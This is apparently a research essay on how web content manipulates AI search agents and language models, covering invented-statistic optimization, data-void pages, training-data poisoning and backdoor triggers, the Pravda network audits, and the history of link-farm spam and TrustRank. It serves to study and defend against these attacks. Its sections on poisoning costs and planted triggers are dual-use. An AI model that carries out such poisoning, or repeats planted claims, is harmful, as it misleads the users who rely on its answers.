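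An invented statistic may attract the same citation as a real one, but it misleads readers instead of making the page more useful. In Kong and colleagues' experiment, an automatic checker flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics because they contained numbers that the products' specifications did not support. The instructions for adding statistics allow hypothetical figures. All five methods also rewrote the customer reviews, which no honest shop could do, and the checker did not cover those reviews.

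References can also make a page look better supported than it is. *GEO-Flag* (2026) estimates that more than 65% of the links cited on pages it detected as optimized have low verifiability. A model that counts references without opening them would credit such a page for support that a reader can't check.

Martinez proposes four conditions for legitimate optimization. The facts must stay true, and readers must be able to verify the statistics, reviews and references. The page must inform readers and not give hidden commands to a model. It must also disclose its commercial purpose and treat competitors fairly.

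Google gives more weight to the publisher's purpose. Its spam policy covers techniques that deceive users or manipulate its systems into featuring content prominently, including attempts to manipulate AI-written answers. The two approaches can lead to different judgments when a company publishes an accurate comparison of ten products with its own at the top. The page could satisfy Martinez's conditions if the company disclosed its interest, but a critic could still call it manipulation if the company wrote it mainly for AI systems to repeat.

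Google (2026) announced a guide to legitimate optimization in May. Previsible's *Google Just Published Its First Official Guide to AI Search Optimization* quotes it as saying that optimizing for AI answers is "still SEO" (search engine optimization). The guide also says that seeking inauthentic mentions of a brand "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because Google's ranking systems favour quality and its spam systems filter out the rest. Whether such mentions help depends on how well these systems work. In Chen and colleagues' tests of 13 models, Google's three Gemini models were the most likely to endorse the attacker's target once invented pages reached them.

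Some marketers disagree with parts of Google's account. CXL's *Google’s AI search optimization guide is right about the basics* agrees that much of the advice sold as GEO is a waste of time, but argues that the guide leaves out one of the biggest influences on AI citations. Both sides have commercial interests, since Google wants people to trust its results and agencies sell ways to influence them.

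### When one page is the only evidence

In a data void, an adversary can succeed with a single, plainly worded article. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own little-visited website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and cited a made-up South Dakota championship. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

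Few pages covered the topic, and Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed no search interest in it. By the odds rule, the article claiming the win deserved almost no weight, because someone promoting himself would publish it whether or not he had won. But no other page contradicted it, and Ahdritz and Kleiman's tests showed that models readily repeat a poor source in that situation.

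Germain discussed the test in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He also invented a ranking of traffic police by their skill with hula hoops, and the interviewer found an AI Overview repeating it during the conversation. A *Business Insider* reporter then tried to take the hot-dog title with a rival article and failed. Germain thinks this was mainly because his own BBC report and several blog posts had already repeated his claim, even though the BBC report said it was false. If he is right, exposing a false claim can make it appear better supported.

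Google and OpenAI told Germain they already knew about the problem and were working on it. PPC Land reports that Google revised its spam policy on May 15, 2026 to make clear that it also covers AI-written answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, Google says the change only clarifies rules it already enforced. The new wording is not evidence that the same test would now fail.

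### Obscure questions and well-covered ones

In summer 2026, the marketer Deana Burke tested both narrowly worded and popular questions with an invented deodorant called Morrowen. *Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that she paid $11.25 for a web address, built three pages in about an hour, published one post on the newsletter platform Substack and used no fake reviews. Dataiads, a marketing company, reports that the first citation came after about 21 days. ChatGPT then named Morrowen first in all four answers to two narrowly worded questions. On 13 more popular questions, the established brand Native stayed dominant.

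Dataiads adds that Claude and Gemini never named the product, although MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) states that models other than ChatGPT recommended it. Four answers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the contrast matches what Liu and colleagues found with their planted articles.

The reach of such an attack depends on three quantities:

*answers affected = number of times people ask × chance that the pages come back × chance that the agent then repeats the claim*

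An obscure question can be a better target than a popular one, despite its smaller audience. For example, using invented figures, suppose people ask an obscure question 50 times a month. If searches return a planted page 90% of the time and the agent repeats its claim in 80% of those cases, the page affects 36 answers. If people ask a popular question 50,000 times a month, but searches return the page only 0.1% of the time and the agent repeats its claim in 40% of those cases, the page affects 20 answers.

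On popular questions, the main obstacle is probably getting a misleading page into the search results, because models often accept it once it is there. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes a test in which six of nine models recommended an invented business at least 94% of the time when it appeared in the information they received. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested were more cautious on average, but three pages that agreed with each other still misled Gemini 3 Flash on most questions, including some about health and money.

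Even real companies have trouble appearing in answers to general questions. Martinez cites a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognized 99% of the products when asked about them by name, but mentioned them in only 3% of answers to questions that asked for a product of that type. An adversary faces the same competition, and Puerto and colleagues found that an adversary's gains shrink when rivals use the same methods.

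An obscure question can be risky even if few people ask it, because someone looking for a small company's support number or evidence about a rare supplement may find only one page and have nothing to compare it with. Agents can also turn a popular question into obscure ones. If an agent splits a question about retirement accounts into several narrow searches, one may lead to a data void the user never asked about.

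## Planting text for models to learn or retrieve

A planted page influences an agent's answer only if a search returns it. An adversary might have a more lasting effect by getting text into a model's training data, because what the model learned would stay in its weights after the page was gone. The text could teach a false claim, a preference for a brand or trust in a particular website. Most experiments have tested something simpler, a fault that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

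### Getting text into a training set

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could reliably get chosen material into a large dataset. One weakness was that many collections of captioned images listed the images' web addresses instead of storing the images. Each user had to download the images, sometimes years later, when some of the domains had expired. Anyone who bought an expired domain could choose what later users downloaded from it.

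At 2023 prices, someone could have controlled 0.01% of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M by spending less than $60 a year on domains that hosted them. Researchers bought some of these domains, served no false images, and counted over 800 downloads in six months that they could have altered. They checked two datasets for signs that someone had already replaced images this way and found none.

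The other weakness was in Wikipedia's snapshots, which developers use for training instead of crawling the live site. Volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps any false edit that is live when the page is copied. Pages were copied in a predictable order, so an adversary could have edited a page just before it was copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could have affected 6.5% of English articles, though they expected editing limits and bans to lower the figure in practice.

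Six of the image datasets now publish a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code that changes if the file does, so users can reject altered files. This check also rejects files with harmless changes. Of 3.3 million images in a 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The researchers notified Wikipedia and proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot while editors corrected it. Neither approach works for a general web crawl, which has no trusted original to compare with.

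An adversary can also post comments on other people's pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such a comment would end up in training data:

*chance of inclusion = share of pages with comments × share of comments that survive text extraction × share of those pages that pass the filters*

The result was 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5%, or about 0.13%. An adversary who wanted 250 planted documents would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. The researchers simulated the comments and used one openly published set of filters, so the rate for a commercial developer could be quite different. The 0.13% estimate may also be too high, because many sites block automated posting in ways that a saved page doesn't show.

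### A fixed number of documents

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and others. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. Each planted document started with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random text.

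With 250 planted documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack failed with 100 documents.

The models had learned to malfunction when given a trigger phrase, and they wrote normally without it. They had not learned to believe a claim or trust a website. A rare trigger phrase probably has few other uses in the training data, so little other text counteracts the planted documents. Someone who wanted a model to trust a counterfeit newspaper over Reuters would have to outweigh everything else about Reuters in its training data. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents that would take.

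Even for triggered behaviour, the number of planted examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer one named person in German and found that this needed at least about 500 planted examples when the model trained on 128 examples at a time. Adding clean data weakened the effect of 500 planted examples, but the effect of 1,500 survived up to 400,000 clean examples. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that models' sensitivity to planted text also depends on their size and on how far training has progressed. In a related test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text slowly weakened the planted behaviour.

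### Planting a rule or a preference

Ordinary prose can teach a model a harmful rule that survives later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted documents in models' pretraining data that presented a harmful command as the normal response to a certain trigger. They then trained the models as agents on clean data. The model with 4 billion weights still issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of tasks containing the more effective of two triggers. The rate was 52% for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13% for one with 600 million.

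The planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 100 million tokens. That is more than 200 times as much text as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model still sometimes issued the command when planted text made up only 0.0005% of the data.

Graf and colleagues tested for a general preference for one brand over another, which is closer to source preference. They planted short questions and answers that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the promoted brand than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table shows the change in this rate compared with a model trained on clean text.

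| Model size | Planted share of training text | Change after pretraining | Change after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 points |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.001% | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 1.3 billion weights | 0.1% | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Clean instruction training removed most of the preference, especially in the larger models. With only 20 test questions for each pair of brands, a change of 2.6 points may be noise. When the planted text was not labeled as a question and answer, the largest model showed no lasting preference.

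Here too, the amount of planted text may matter more than its share of the data. A model with 65 million weights was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, 0.01% of its data, and one with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000, or 0.001%. Before instruction training, their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 points.

It is not clear why Hu and colleagues' rule lasted while these brand preferences faded. Instruction training may change how a model answers ordinary questions without changing how it responds to a rare trigger. Hu and colleagues also used varied, full-length documents and counted one success in 32 attempts as enough, which is a much easier standard to meet.

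### Two audits of the Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models by planting text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) counts 150 domains and cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The non-profit concluded that the network was probably aimed at AI models, a tactic it called "LLM grooming", partly because few people read the sites. One English-language site averaged 955 visitors a month. But the low readership could also mean that the network was aimed at people and failed to reach them.

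NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. For each claim, it asked a neutral question, asked a question that assumed the claim was true, and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. For *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in April 2025, a month after NewsGuard published its results. They used five of NewsGuard's prompts, three prompts about widely debunked claims, and five prompts about very specific claims found in Pravda stories.

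| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported a false claim | 34% | 5% |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | 12% | 8% |

The audits differ much more on how often chatbots repeated the network's claims than on how often they cited it. Prompts and scoring probably explain much of the difference in repetition. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts assumed the false claim was true or sought misinformation. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat, while Alyukov and colleagues required the chatbot to confirm the claim. The choice of chatbots may matter too, but NewsGuard didn't publish results for each chatbot. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts.

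In the later audit, all 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's prompts or the very specific ones. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cited the network because of data voids, not because it had successfully groomed them. This explanation of the citations is plausible, though it rests on a small set of prompts. The audit is weaker evidence against an effect through training, because planted training text should also matter most on subjects about which a model has read little else, and a model can repeat what it learned without citing anything.

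The Pravda network also can't account for all the errors in that audit. Only four of the 21 answers that supported a false claim used a Pravda link to do so. Gemini gave about two thirds of the 21, but nearly all the citations of Pravda sites came from Copilot. The other 17 answers may have come from different pages, training data or guesses.

### Telling retrieval from training

A chatbot that cites a very recent page must have found it by searching. In NewsGuard's audit, one chatbot repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump and attributed it to a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025. NewsGuard published the audit on March 6, far too soon for a developer to have released a model trained on that article.

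GDI's audit *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets barely covered. For example, Russia claimed in July 2026 to have captured a Ukrainian village, and Mistral sometimes confirmed the capture as a fact "as of August 2026". When asked about contested or false claims, both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their 128 answers. Claude presented it as true in about 20% of all such answers, and Mistral in about 34%. GDI chose known data voids, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

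GDI also had Claude search with 191 sites blocked. The number of answers for which the search returned any of those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change. Other pages may have carried the same claims, though 34 answers are too few to be sure.

The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported in July 2026 that the think tank Demos had examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six answers supported claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, and 52% rebutted them. Neither this test nor GDI's was limited to the Pravda network, so they can't settle the dispute about it.

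Researchers could test whether training on the network's pages affects a model by turning off search and asking about false claims that appeared only on the network. They could compare a version of the model whose training data ended before those claims appeared with one whose data ended afterward. A stronger test would be to train two models on data that differs only in whether it includes the network's pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data, so training a matching model with those pages included would provide the comparison.

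The model trained on those pages might believe more of the network's claims without trusting the network's sites any more than the other model does. Swapping the addresses on new articles would test trust in the sites separately.

### Building a good record before lying

An adversary could run an accurate website for years, let models learn that it is reliable, and only then publish a lie. The lie would not have to enter the training data, because models could find it through search. The accurate articles could take little work to produce, since the adversary could copy well-known facts.

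A long record can also protect a site after people catch it lying. Suppose an agent estimates a site's accuracy with a simple rule:

*estimated accuracy = (correct reports + 1) ÷ (all reports + 2)*

The estimate for a site with no record starts at 50% and reaches 99% after 98 correct reports. Lowering it to 90% would then take ten detected lies. A model's learned trust might last even longer, until its developer retrains the model.

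The experiments by Souly, Hu and Graf and their colleagues all planted unwanted text without first building a good record, so they did not test this strategy. The nearest evidence comes from work on implicit meta-learning by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Their model learned more from new statements marked with a tag that had a good record than from equally accurate statements marked with a tag that had a bad one. The tags were artificial and the new statements were true, so the result doesn't show that a real website's good record would help it spread a lie.

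Carlini and colleagues note that attackers already buy expired domains to exploit the trust they still carry. An adversary can also imitate a reference work. In June 2026, InternetUA described a Bloomberg investigation of leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents set out plans for fake think tanks and Wikipedia-like sites intended to influence search engines and chatbots. One project, aimed at Germany, called for about 200,000 pages. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before their hosting company blocked them.

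## How link-based trust worked and how spammers defeated it

Fake think tanks and imitation reference works are recent versions of an old problem. In the late 1990s, search engines began using the links to a page to measure its importance, and people soon learned to create fake links. Researchers analysed spammers' methods and the defences against them mathematically, so we can calculate how much a fake page helped a spammer and how much each defence reduced that benefit.

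### Counting links as votes

Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues described the best-known method in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998). PageRank treats each link to a page as a vote for it. A vote counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. With N pages on the web and a constant c, the damping factor, usually set at 0.85, the formula is:

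*score of a page = c × (sum, over all pages that link to it, of their score ÷ their number of links) + (1 − c) ÷ N*

Suppose a newspaper's page has a score of 20/N and links to four pages. Each of the four gets a quarter of the score, or 5/N, which damping reduces to 4.25/N. Every page also receives a basic score of 0.15/N, so if one of the four has no other incoming links, it scores 4.4/N. The average page scores 1/N, as long as every page links somewhere.

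Each page's score depends on the scores of other pages, so a computer can solve the formula by giving every page the same starting score and then applying the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. The 1998 report explains the scores by imagining a web surfer who, at each step, usually follows a random link but 15% of the time jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there in the long run.

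According to the report, PageRank measures "human interest and attention", which is closer to popularity or authority than to credibility. People link to pages they trust, but also to pages they find funny or want to criticise, and PageRank counts all these links as votes in favour.

### The arithmetic of a link farm

PageRank's main weakness is that every page gets a basic score of 0.15/N and can pass most of it on, so anyone who can create pages can use them to raise the scores of the pages they link to. Computing Reviews' *Adversarial Information Retrieval* explains that additional pages cost almost nothing. A spammer had to pay for a domain name and a server address, but could spread that cost over many pages or avoid it by using a free blog host.

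A link farm is a group of pages created to link to a target and raise its rank. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina (2005), in *Link Spam Alliances*, calculated how much a target could gain from one. In their model, k boosting pages link only to the target, and the target links back to all of them. If no outside pages link to the farm, each boosting page has its basic score plus an equal share of the target's vote:

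*score of a boosting page = c × target's score ÷ k + (1 − c) ÷ N*

The target has its own basic score plus the votes of all k boosting pages:

*target's score = c × k × score of a boosting page + (1 − c) ÷ N*

Substituting the boosting page's score into the target's formula and solving for the target's score gives:

*target's score = (ck + 1) ÷ (N × (1 + c))*

With c = 0.85 and k = 1,000, the target scores about 460/N, which is about 3,000 times the 0.15/N of a page that nobody links to.

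The farm gets this result by concentrating score on one page. Its 1,001 pages have a combined score of 1,001/N, the same as 1,001 average pages, but the target has 46% of that total. The target's links back to the boosting pages help because they keep its vote circulating inside the farm. The table applies Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's model with c = 0.85.

| Arrangement | Target's score, in multiples of 1/N |
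|---|---|
| No page links to the target | 0.15 |
| 1,000 pages link to the target, which links to nothing | 128 |
| 1,000 pages link to the target, which links back to them | 460 |
| Two farms of 1,000 pages, whose targets link only to each other | 851 each |

The last row shows why spammers might cooperate. Two targets that link to each other no longer return any score to their boosting pages, which nobody needs to visit. But cooperation doesn't always help. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina modelled a ring of ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages each, and the largest farm's target scored lower than it would have alone. They suggest that its owner might leave the ring or charge the other owners for staying in it.

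A spammer can also plant links on other people's pages, for example in a web directory or on an unmoderated message board. If a page with a score of 1,000/N has ten links and one leads to the spammer's target, that link raises the target's score as much as 667 additional boosting pages would.

Search engines could look for farms by the pattern of their links. Software generates many large farms, so thousands of their pages can have exactly the same number of links. Another method looks for groups of pages whose total score is much higher than the score they receive from outside. Such groups can multiply that outside score by up to 1 ÷ (1 − c), or about 6.7, by linking to each other. But bloggers who often link to each other can produce the same pattern, and a careful spammer can make a farm irregular by accepting a slightly lower score.

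### Letting trust flow from chosen sites

The alternative was to begin with sites that a person had checked. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, relied on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. In TrustRank, an expert chooses a small set of reputable sites, called seeds, and trust flows out from them along links. The formula is the same as PageRank's, except that only the seeds receive a basic score:

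*trust in a site = c × (sum, over all sites that link to it, of their trust ÷ their number of links) + basic score*

*basic score = (1 − c) ÷ number of seeds for a seed, and 0 for any other site*

Trust weakens with distance from the seeds because damping removes 15% of it at each step. Each site also divides its trust among the sites it links to, on the theory that someone who links to hundreds of sites has probably chosen each one less carefully. If every site on a path links to ten sites, each link passes on 8.5% of a site's trust, and only 0.06% of the original trust remains after three steps.

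TrustRank makes the size of a farm irrelevant, because boosting pages no longer have a basic score to pass on. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's formula for the target then becomes:

*trust in the target = c × trust arriving through outside links ÷ (1 − c²)*

The formula no longer contains k, the number of boosting pages, so a farm with a million of them does no better than a farm with one. Having one does help, because exchanging links with it recirculates the trust that arrives and makes the target's score about 3.6 times what it would be with none. But if no trust arrives from outside the farm, the target's score is zero, so a spammer has to get a link from a site that the seeds' trust reaches.

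### How TrustRank did on real sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on about 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. To find seed sites from which trust could reach many others, they ran PageRank with all the links reversed, which favours sites that link out widely. Many of the top-scoring sites were spam. Spammers had copied the Open Directory, a large public directory of websites, partly to attract links from honest sites.

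The researchers took the top 25,000 sites and removed those that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900. Gyöngyi examined the top 1,250 of these and accepted 178. Each had to be free of spam and have its contents controlled by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, government body or company.

To check the results, Gyöngyi also classified a separate sample of sites. Of the 748 usable sites, 613 were good and 135 were spam. The researchers sorted all the sites by PageRank and divided them into 20 groups, each with 5% of the total PageRank, so the top group had 86 sites and the last had 5 million. They then sorted the sites by TrustRank and divided them into groups of the same sizes.

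Almost 20% of the sampled sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam, as were 50% in the ninth and tenth groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank moved spam sites from the second PageRank group down seven groups on average, while most good sites stayed roughly where they were. These percentages are imprecise because the sample included only 50 sites from each PageRank group, and some were unusable.

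TrustRank was much less useful further down the list. Among sampled sites in its top ten groups, 86% were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and those groups contained only 55% of the good sites. More than a third of all the sites had no incoming links, so they scored zero unless they were seeds. An honest new site that nobody had linked to therefore got the same score as an unlinked spam site.

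The same person chose the seeds and judged the sample. Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias but say they could not find an independent expert with enough time. They also left out 22 sites that hosted personal pages, because so many people wrote for them that they couldn't classify a whole site as good or bad. The test therefore doesn't cover the problem that open publishing platforms now pose for AI search.

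### Seeds, topics and planted links

TrustRank depends heavily on which seed sites the expert chooses. If a seed's owner sells it or starts linking carelessly, TrustRank passes trust to sites that don't deserve it. Gyöngyi and colleagues preferred sites run by established organisations partly because these were less likely to deteriorate soon.

The choice of seeds also favours some topics over others. Suppose that 90 of 100 seeds are about computing and 10 are about gardening, and that sites on the two topics never link to each other. Computing sites will share 90% of the trust and gardening sites 10%. If there are equal numbers of each, the average computing site will have nine times the trust of the average gardening site, even if both are equally honest. *Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up, calculates trust separately for different topics.

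The most direct attack is to obtain links from trusted sites. A spammer can post them on a good site's unmoderated message board or pay an owner to add them. Gyöngyi and colleagues also describe "honey pots", sites that offer something useful, such as copies of technical manuals, and contain hidden links to spam. Honest site owners link to the manuals, and some of their sites' trust passes through the hidden links to the spam. TrustRank counts all of these links because it has no information about why a link exists.

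Comparing a site's two scores can expose farms that have a few trusted links. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe a measure called relative spam mass:

*relative spam mass = (ordinary PageRank − PageRank with a basic score only for known good sites) ÷ ordinary PageRank*

A value near 1 means that almost all of a site's score comes from pages outside the trusted set's reach, as it would for the target of a large farm. In the same AltaVista index, this method identified about 25,000 sites, roughly 95% of which were targets of very large farms. The largest farms were the easiest to distinguish, so the 95% figure doesn't measure how many smaller farms the method missed.

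### Distrust flowing backwards

Search engines can also start with known spam. A method called anti-TrustRank sends distrust backwards along links, from a spam page to the pages that link to it. Good pages seldom link to spam, so linking to it is a reason for suspicion. A link from a spam page is poor evidence against the page it leads to, because spam pages often link to respectable sites to look useful.

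In a link farm, this method can expose the boosting pages once someone has identified the target. Known boosting pages can also expose the target if it links back to them. A spammer could avoid this second kind of detection by removing the links back, but in the example with 1,000 boosting pages, that would lower the target's score from 460/N to 128/N. Distrust can be useful even without proving that a page is spam, because it can make the best-performing farm riskier to run.

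Like trust, distrust can reach the wrong pages. A respectable forum will receive some if spammers post links there, and so will an honest directory if a site it lists later turns to spam. The method also needs known spam to start from, so a new farm with no connection to known spam receives no distrust.

### Why false identities are hard to exclude

Link farms are a form of Sybil attack, in which someone gains influence in a system by creating many false identities. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proved that symmetric reputation measures can't prevent such attacks. A measure is symmetric if a participant's score depends only on the pattern of links and not on who the participant is. PageRank is symmetric, since two pages that traded all their incoming and outgoing links would also trade scores.

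According to the theorem, a participant can sometimes improve its rank under any symmetric measure by creating false identities. The only exceptions are trivial measures, such as one that gives everybody the same score.

To see why, suppose that Mallory ranks below Alice. Mallory creates a false identity for every participant, including Alice, and copies every link among them. The false Alice now has the same position in the copied network as the real Alice has in the original. A symmetric measure scores participants only by their position, so it must give both the same score. Mallory, who ranked below Alice, therefore has an identity that ranks level with her. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, the theorem holds even if an attacker can add only one false identity.

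Under the theorem's strict standard, a measure fails if even one participant in one possible network can gain a little. The theorem doesn't show that attacks always take few resources or that all symmetric measures are equally weak. *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense* (2018) therefore compares measures by the resources an attack takes relative to what it gains, and by how much each measure distorts the ranking of honest sites. It proposes a version of PageRank that does better on both if the honest part of the web is well connected.

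A measure can avoid the problem by treating one participant as special. PathRank, for example, scores participants by how closely links of trust connect them to a fixed starting participant. Mallory can copy the whole network, but the copy connects to the start only through links that honest participants have given to Mallory. Every false identity is therefore at least as far from the start as Mallory was. Mallory also cannot increase the distance of anyone closer to the start, because that person's shortest path does not pass through Mallory. Loiseau reports that PathRank meets the theorem's standard.

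TrustRank has a fixed starting point, but the owner of a target page can still multiply its trust by exchanging links between it and another page they control. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar attack on personalised PageRank, in which the random jump always returns to one chosen participant. The attack requires one false identity and two strong links between it and the attacker.

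Max-flow treats links as pipes of limited capacity and scores each participant by how much trust could flow to it from the starting point. All trust that reaches a false identity must first pass through the attacker, so no false identity can outscore the attacker's original one. Stannat and colleagues conclude that attackers also can't improve their own rank, but Loiseau says they can. Loiseau seems right, because an attacker could overtake a rival by cutting off trust that the rival received through the attacker.

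Stannat and colleagues also point out that a measure can meet Cheng and Friedman's standard and still let an attacker gain a lot in total. Under max-flow, for example, ten false identities could each score as highly as the attacker. This would matter to an agent that looks for agreement between sites, because ten moderately trusted sites making the same claim may persuade it more than one highly trusted site.

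### Links in the data that models learn from

An agent that uses a search engine relies on links to the extent that the engine still uses them to judge which sites to trust. Links also affect which pages models are trained on. Common Crawl, an organisation whose copies of the web are a major source of pretraining text, chooses which pages to collect mainly by harmonic centrality. This measure is higher for sites that many other sites can reach by following a few links.

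In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) tested whether visiting the most central sites first finds better text. In simulations that collected 10% of the available pages, this method found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as visiting sites in random order. A crawler that already knew the share of good pages on each site would have found 4 to 8 times as many as random order. The ranges cover the ten programs (classifiers) that rated the pages. These programs mostly estimate how useful a page would be for training, or whether it covers a certain topic, so the results provide little evidence about whether central sites are more accurate.

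Ostendorff also found that differences between sites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in these ratings, and differences between pages on the same site accounted for the rest. Knowing which site a page is on therefore helps predict its rating, but a ranking of sites leaves out about half of the variation.

Choosing training data by scores like PageRank doesn't seem to help either. *Hubs or Fringes* (Badoni, Chen and Wang, 2026) found that a closely related measure did no better than random selection. Betweenness, which measures how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others, was more useful. A model with 1.4 billion weights averaged 41.4% on 23 tests when half of its data came from high-scoring sites and half from low-scoring ones, compared with 39.8% for random selection. Models seem to learn different things from the two groups, so betweenness is not a measure of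 quality. It doesn't measure credibility either, since Facebook scored about eight times as high as the English Wikipedia.

### What carries over to an agent's ranking

Link-farm calculations do not apply to a language model's own preferences, because a model has no explicit link graph from which to calculate how much trust a site would gain from another thousand pages. It also has no seed list for a developer to inspect. If TrustRank's operator finds a bad seed, they can remove it and recalculate every score. A developer who finds that a model trusts a bad site can block the site, but has no comparable way to correct everything else the model learned from it.

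Cheng and Friedman's theorem does not strictly apply either, because models are not symmetric. They treat Reuters differently from an unknown site that publishes the same text, so familiar names work a little like seeds. But if an agent has never encountered any of the sites in its search results, it can judge them only by their contents and their references to each other. Someone could copy the style and cross-references of a group of honest sites, and the agent would have no reason to trust the honest sites more than the copies.

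In Chen and colleagues' tests, invented pages misled most agents more easily when the pages cited each other than when they merely agreed. TrustRank would have given those citations no weight, because no trusted site linked to any of the pages.

Planting something on a trusted site can also be more valuable now than it was under TrustRank. TrustRank gave the target of a planted link only a small fraction of the site's trust, such as 0.85% if the site had 100 links. An agent may trust a post on a site it favours as much as it trusts the site itself.

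Imitating a trusted site's name also worked less well against link scores. In a link graph, a counterfeit newspaper's address is a new site with no incoming links, however closely it resembles the real one. A language model may trust the address somewhat because of the resemblance.

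## How search companies responded, and what worked

TrustRank judged sites by their links, but spammers also stuffed pages with keywords, disguised their pages or hid them on hacked websites. Search companies responded by using programs to recognise spam, ranking poor pages lower and penalising individual sites. From 2010, several field studies measured how much these responses hurt spammers.

### Recognising spam pages

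A spam classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell spam from honest pages. It can use signs in the text, such as a phrase that appears far more often than in normal writing. *Detecting Spam Web Pages Through Content Analysis*, a 2006 paper by Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, tested a combination of such signs on 17,168 pages already labelled as spam or honest. The classifier caught 86% of the 2,364 spam pages and misjudged 3.1% of all pages, or about 530. Of those mistakes, 327 were missed spam and about 200 were honest pages flagged as spam. These honest pages made up about 9% of everything the classifier flagged.

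That share depends on how common spam is. If only 1% of the pages had been spam and the error rates had stayed the same, about 60% of the flagged pages would have been honest. A search engine that deleted every page its classifier flagged could therefore remove many honest pages.

Spammers can also avoid a classifier by cloaking, which means showing a search engine something different from what visitors see. Google's example is a page that shows travel destinations to the search engine and discount drugs to visitors. One way to detect cloaking is to fetch the page twice, once as the search engine's crawler (the program that collects pages) and once as an ordinary visitor, and compare the two versions. *Detecting Semantic Cloaking on the Web* describes a patented alternative, in which a toolbar in people's browsers reports a signature of what they saw. However, honest pages that change rapidly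 may also fail to match.

Cloakers adapted to these checks. Wang, Der and colleagues (2014) found in *Search + Seizure* that sellers of counterfeit luxury goods often sent everyone the same page, with code that made a browser display a shop over it. To see the shop, a search engine had to run the code in a full browser, which takes much more computing power.

Google also prohibits buying links to raise a site's ranking, but allows paid links if the seller marks them so that they don't count towards ranking. It acts against pages with little original content, such as pages of product descriptions that a site copies from a shop to earn commission. Google enforces most of these rules with software, but a human reviewer can also penalise a site, which Google calls a manual action.

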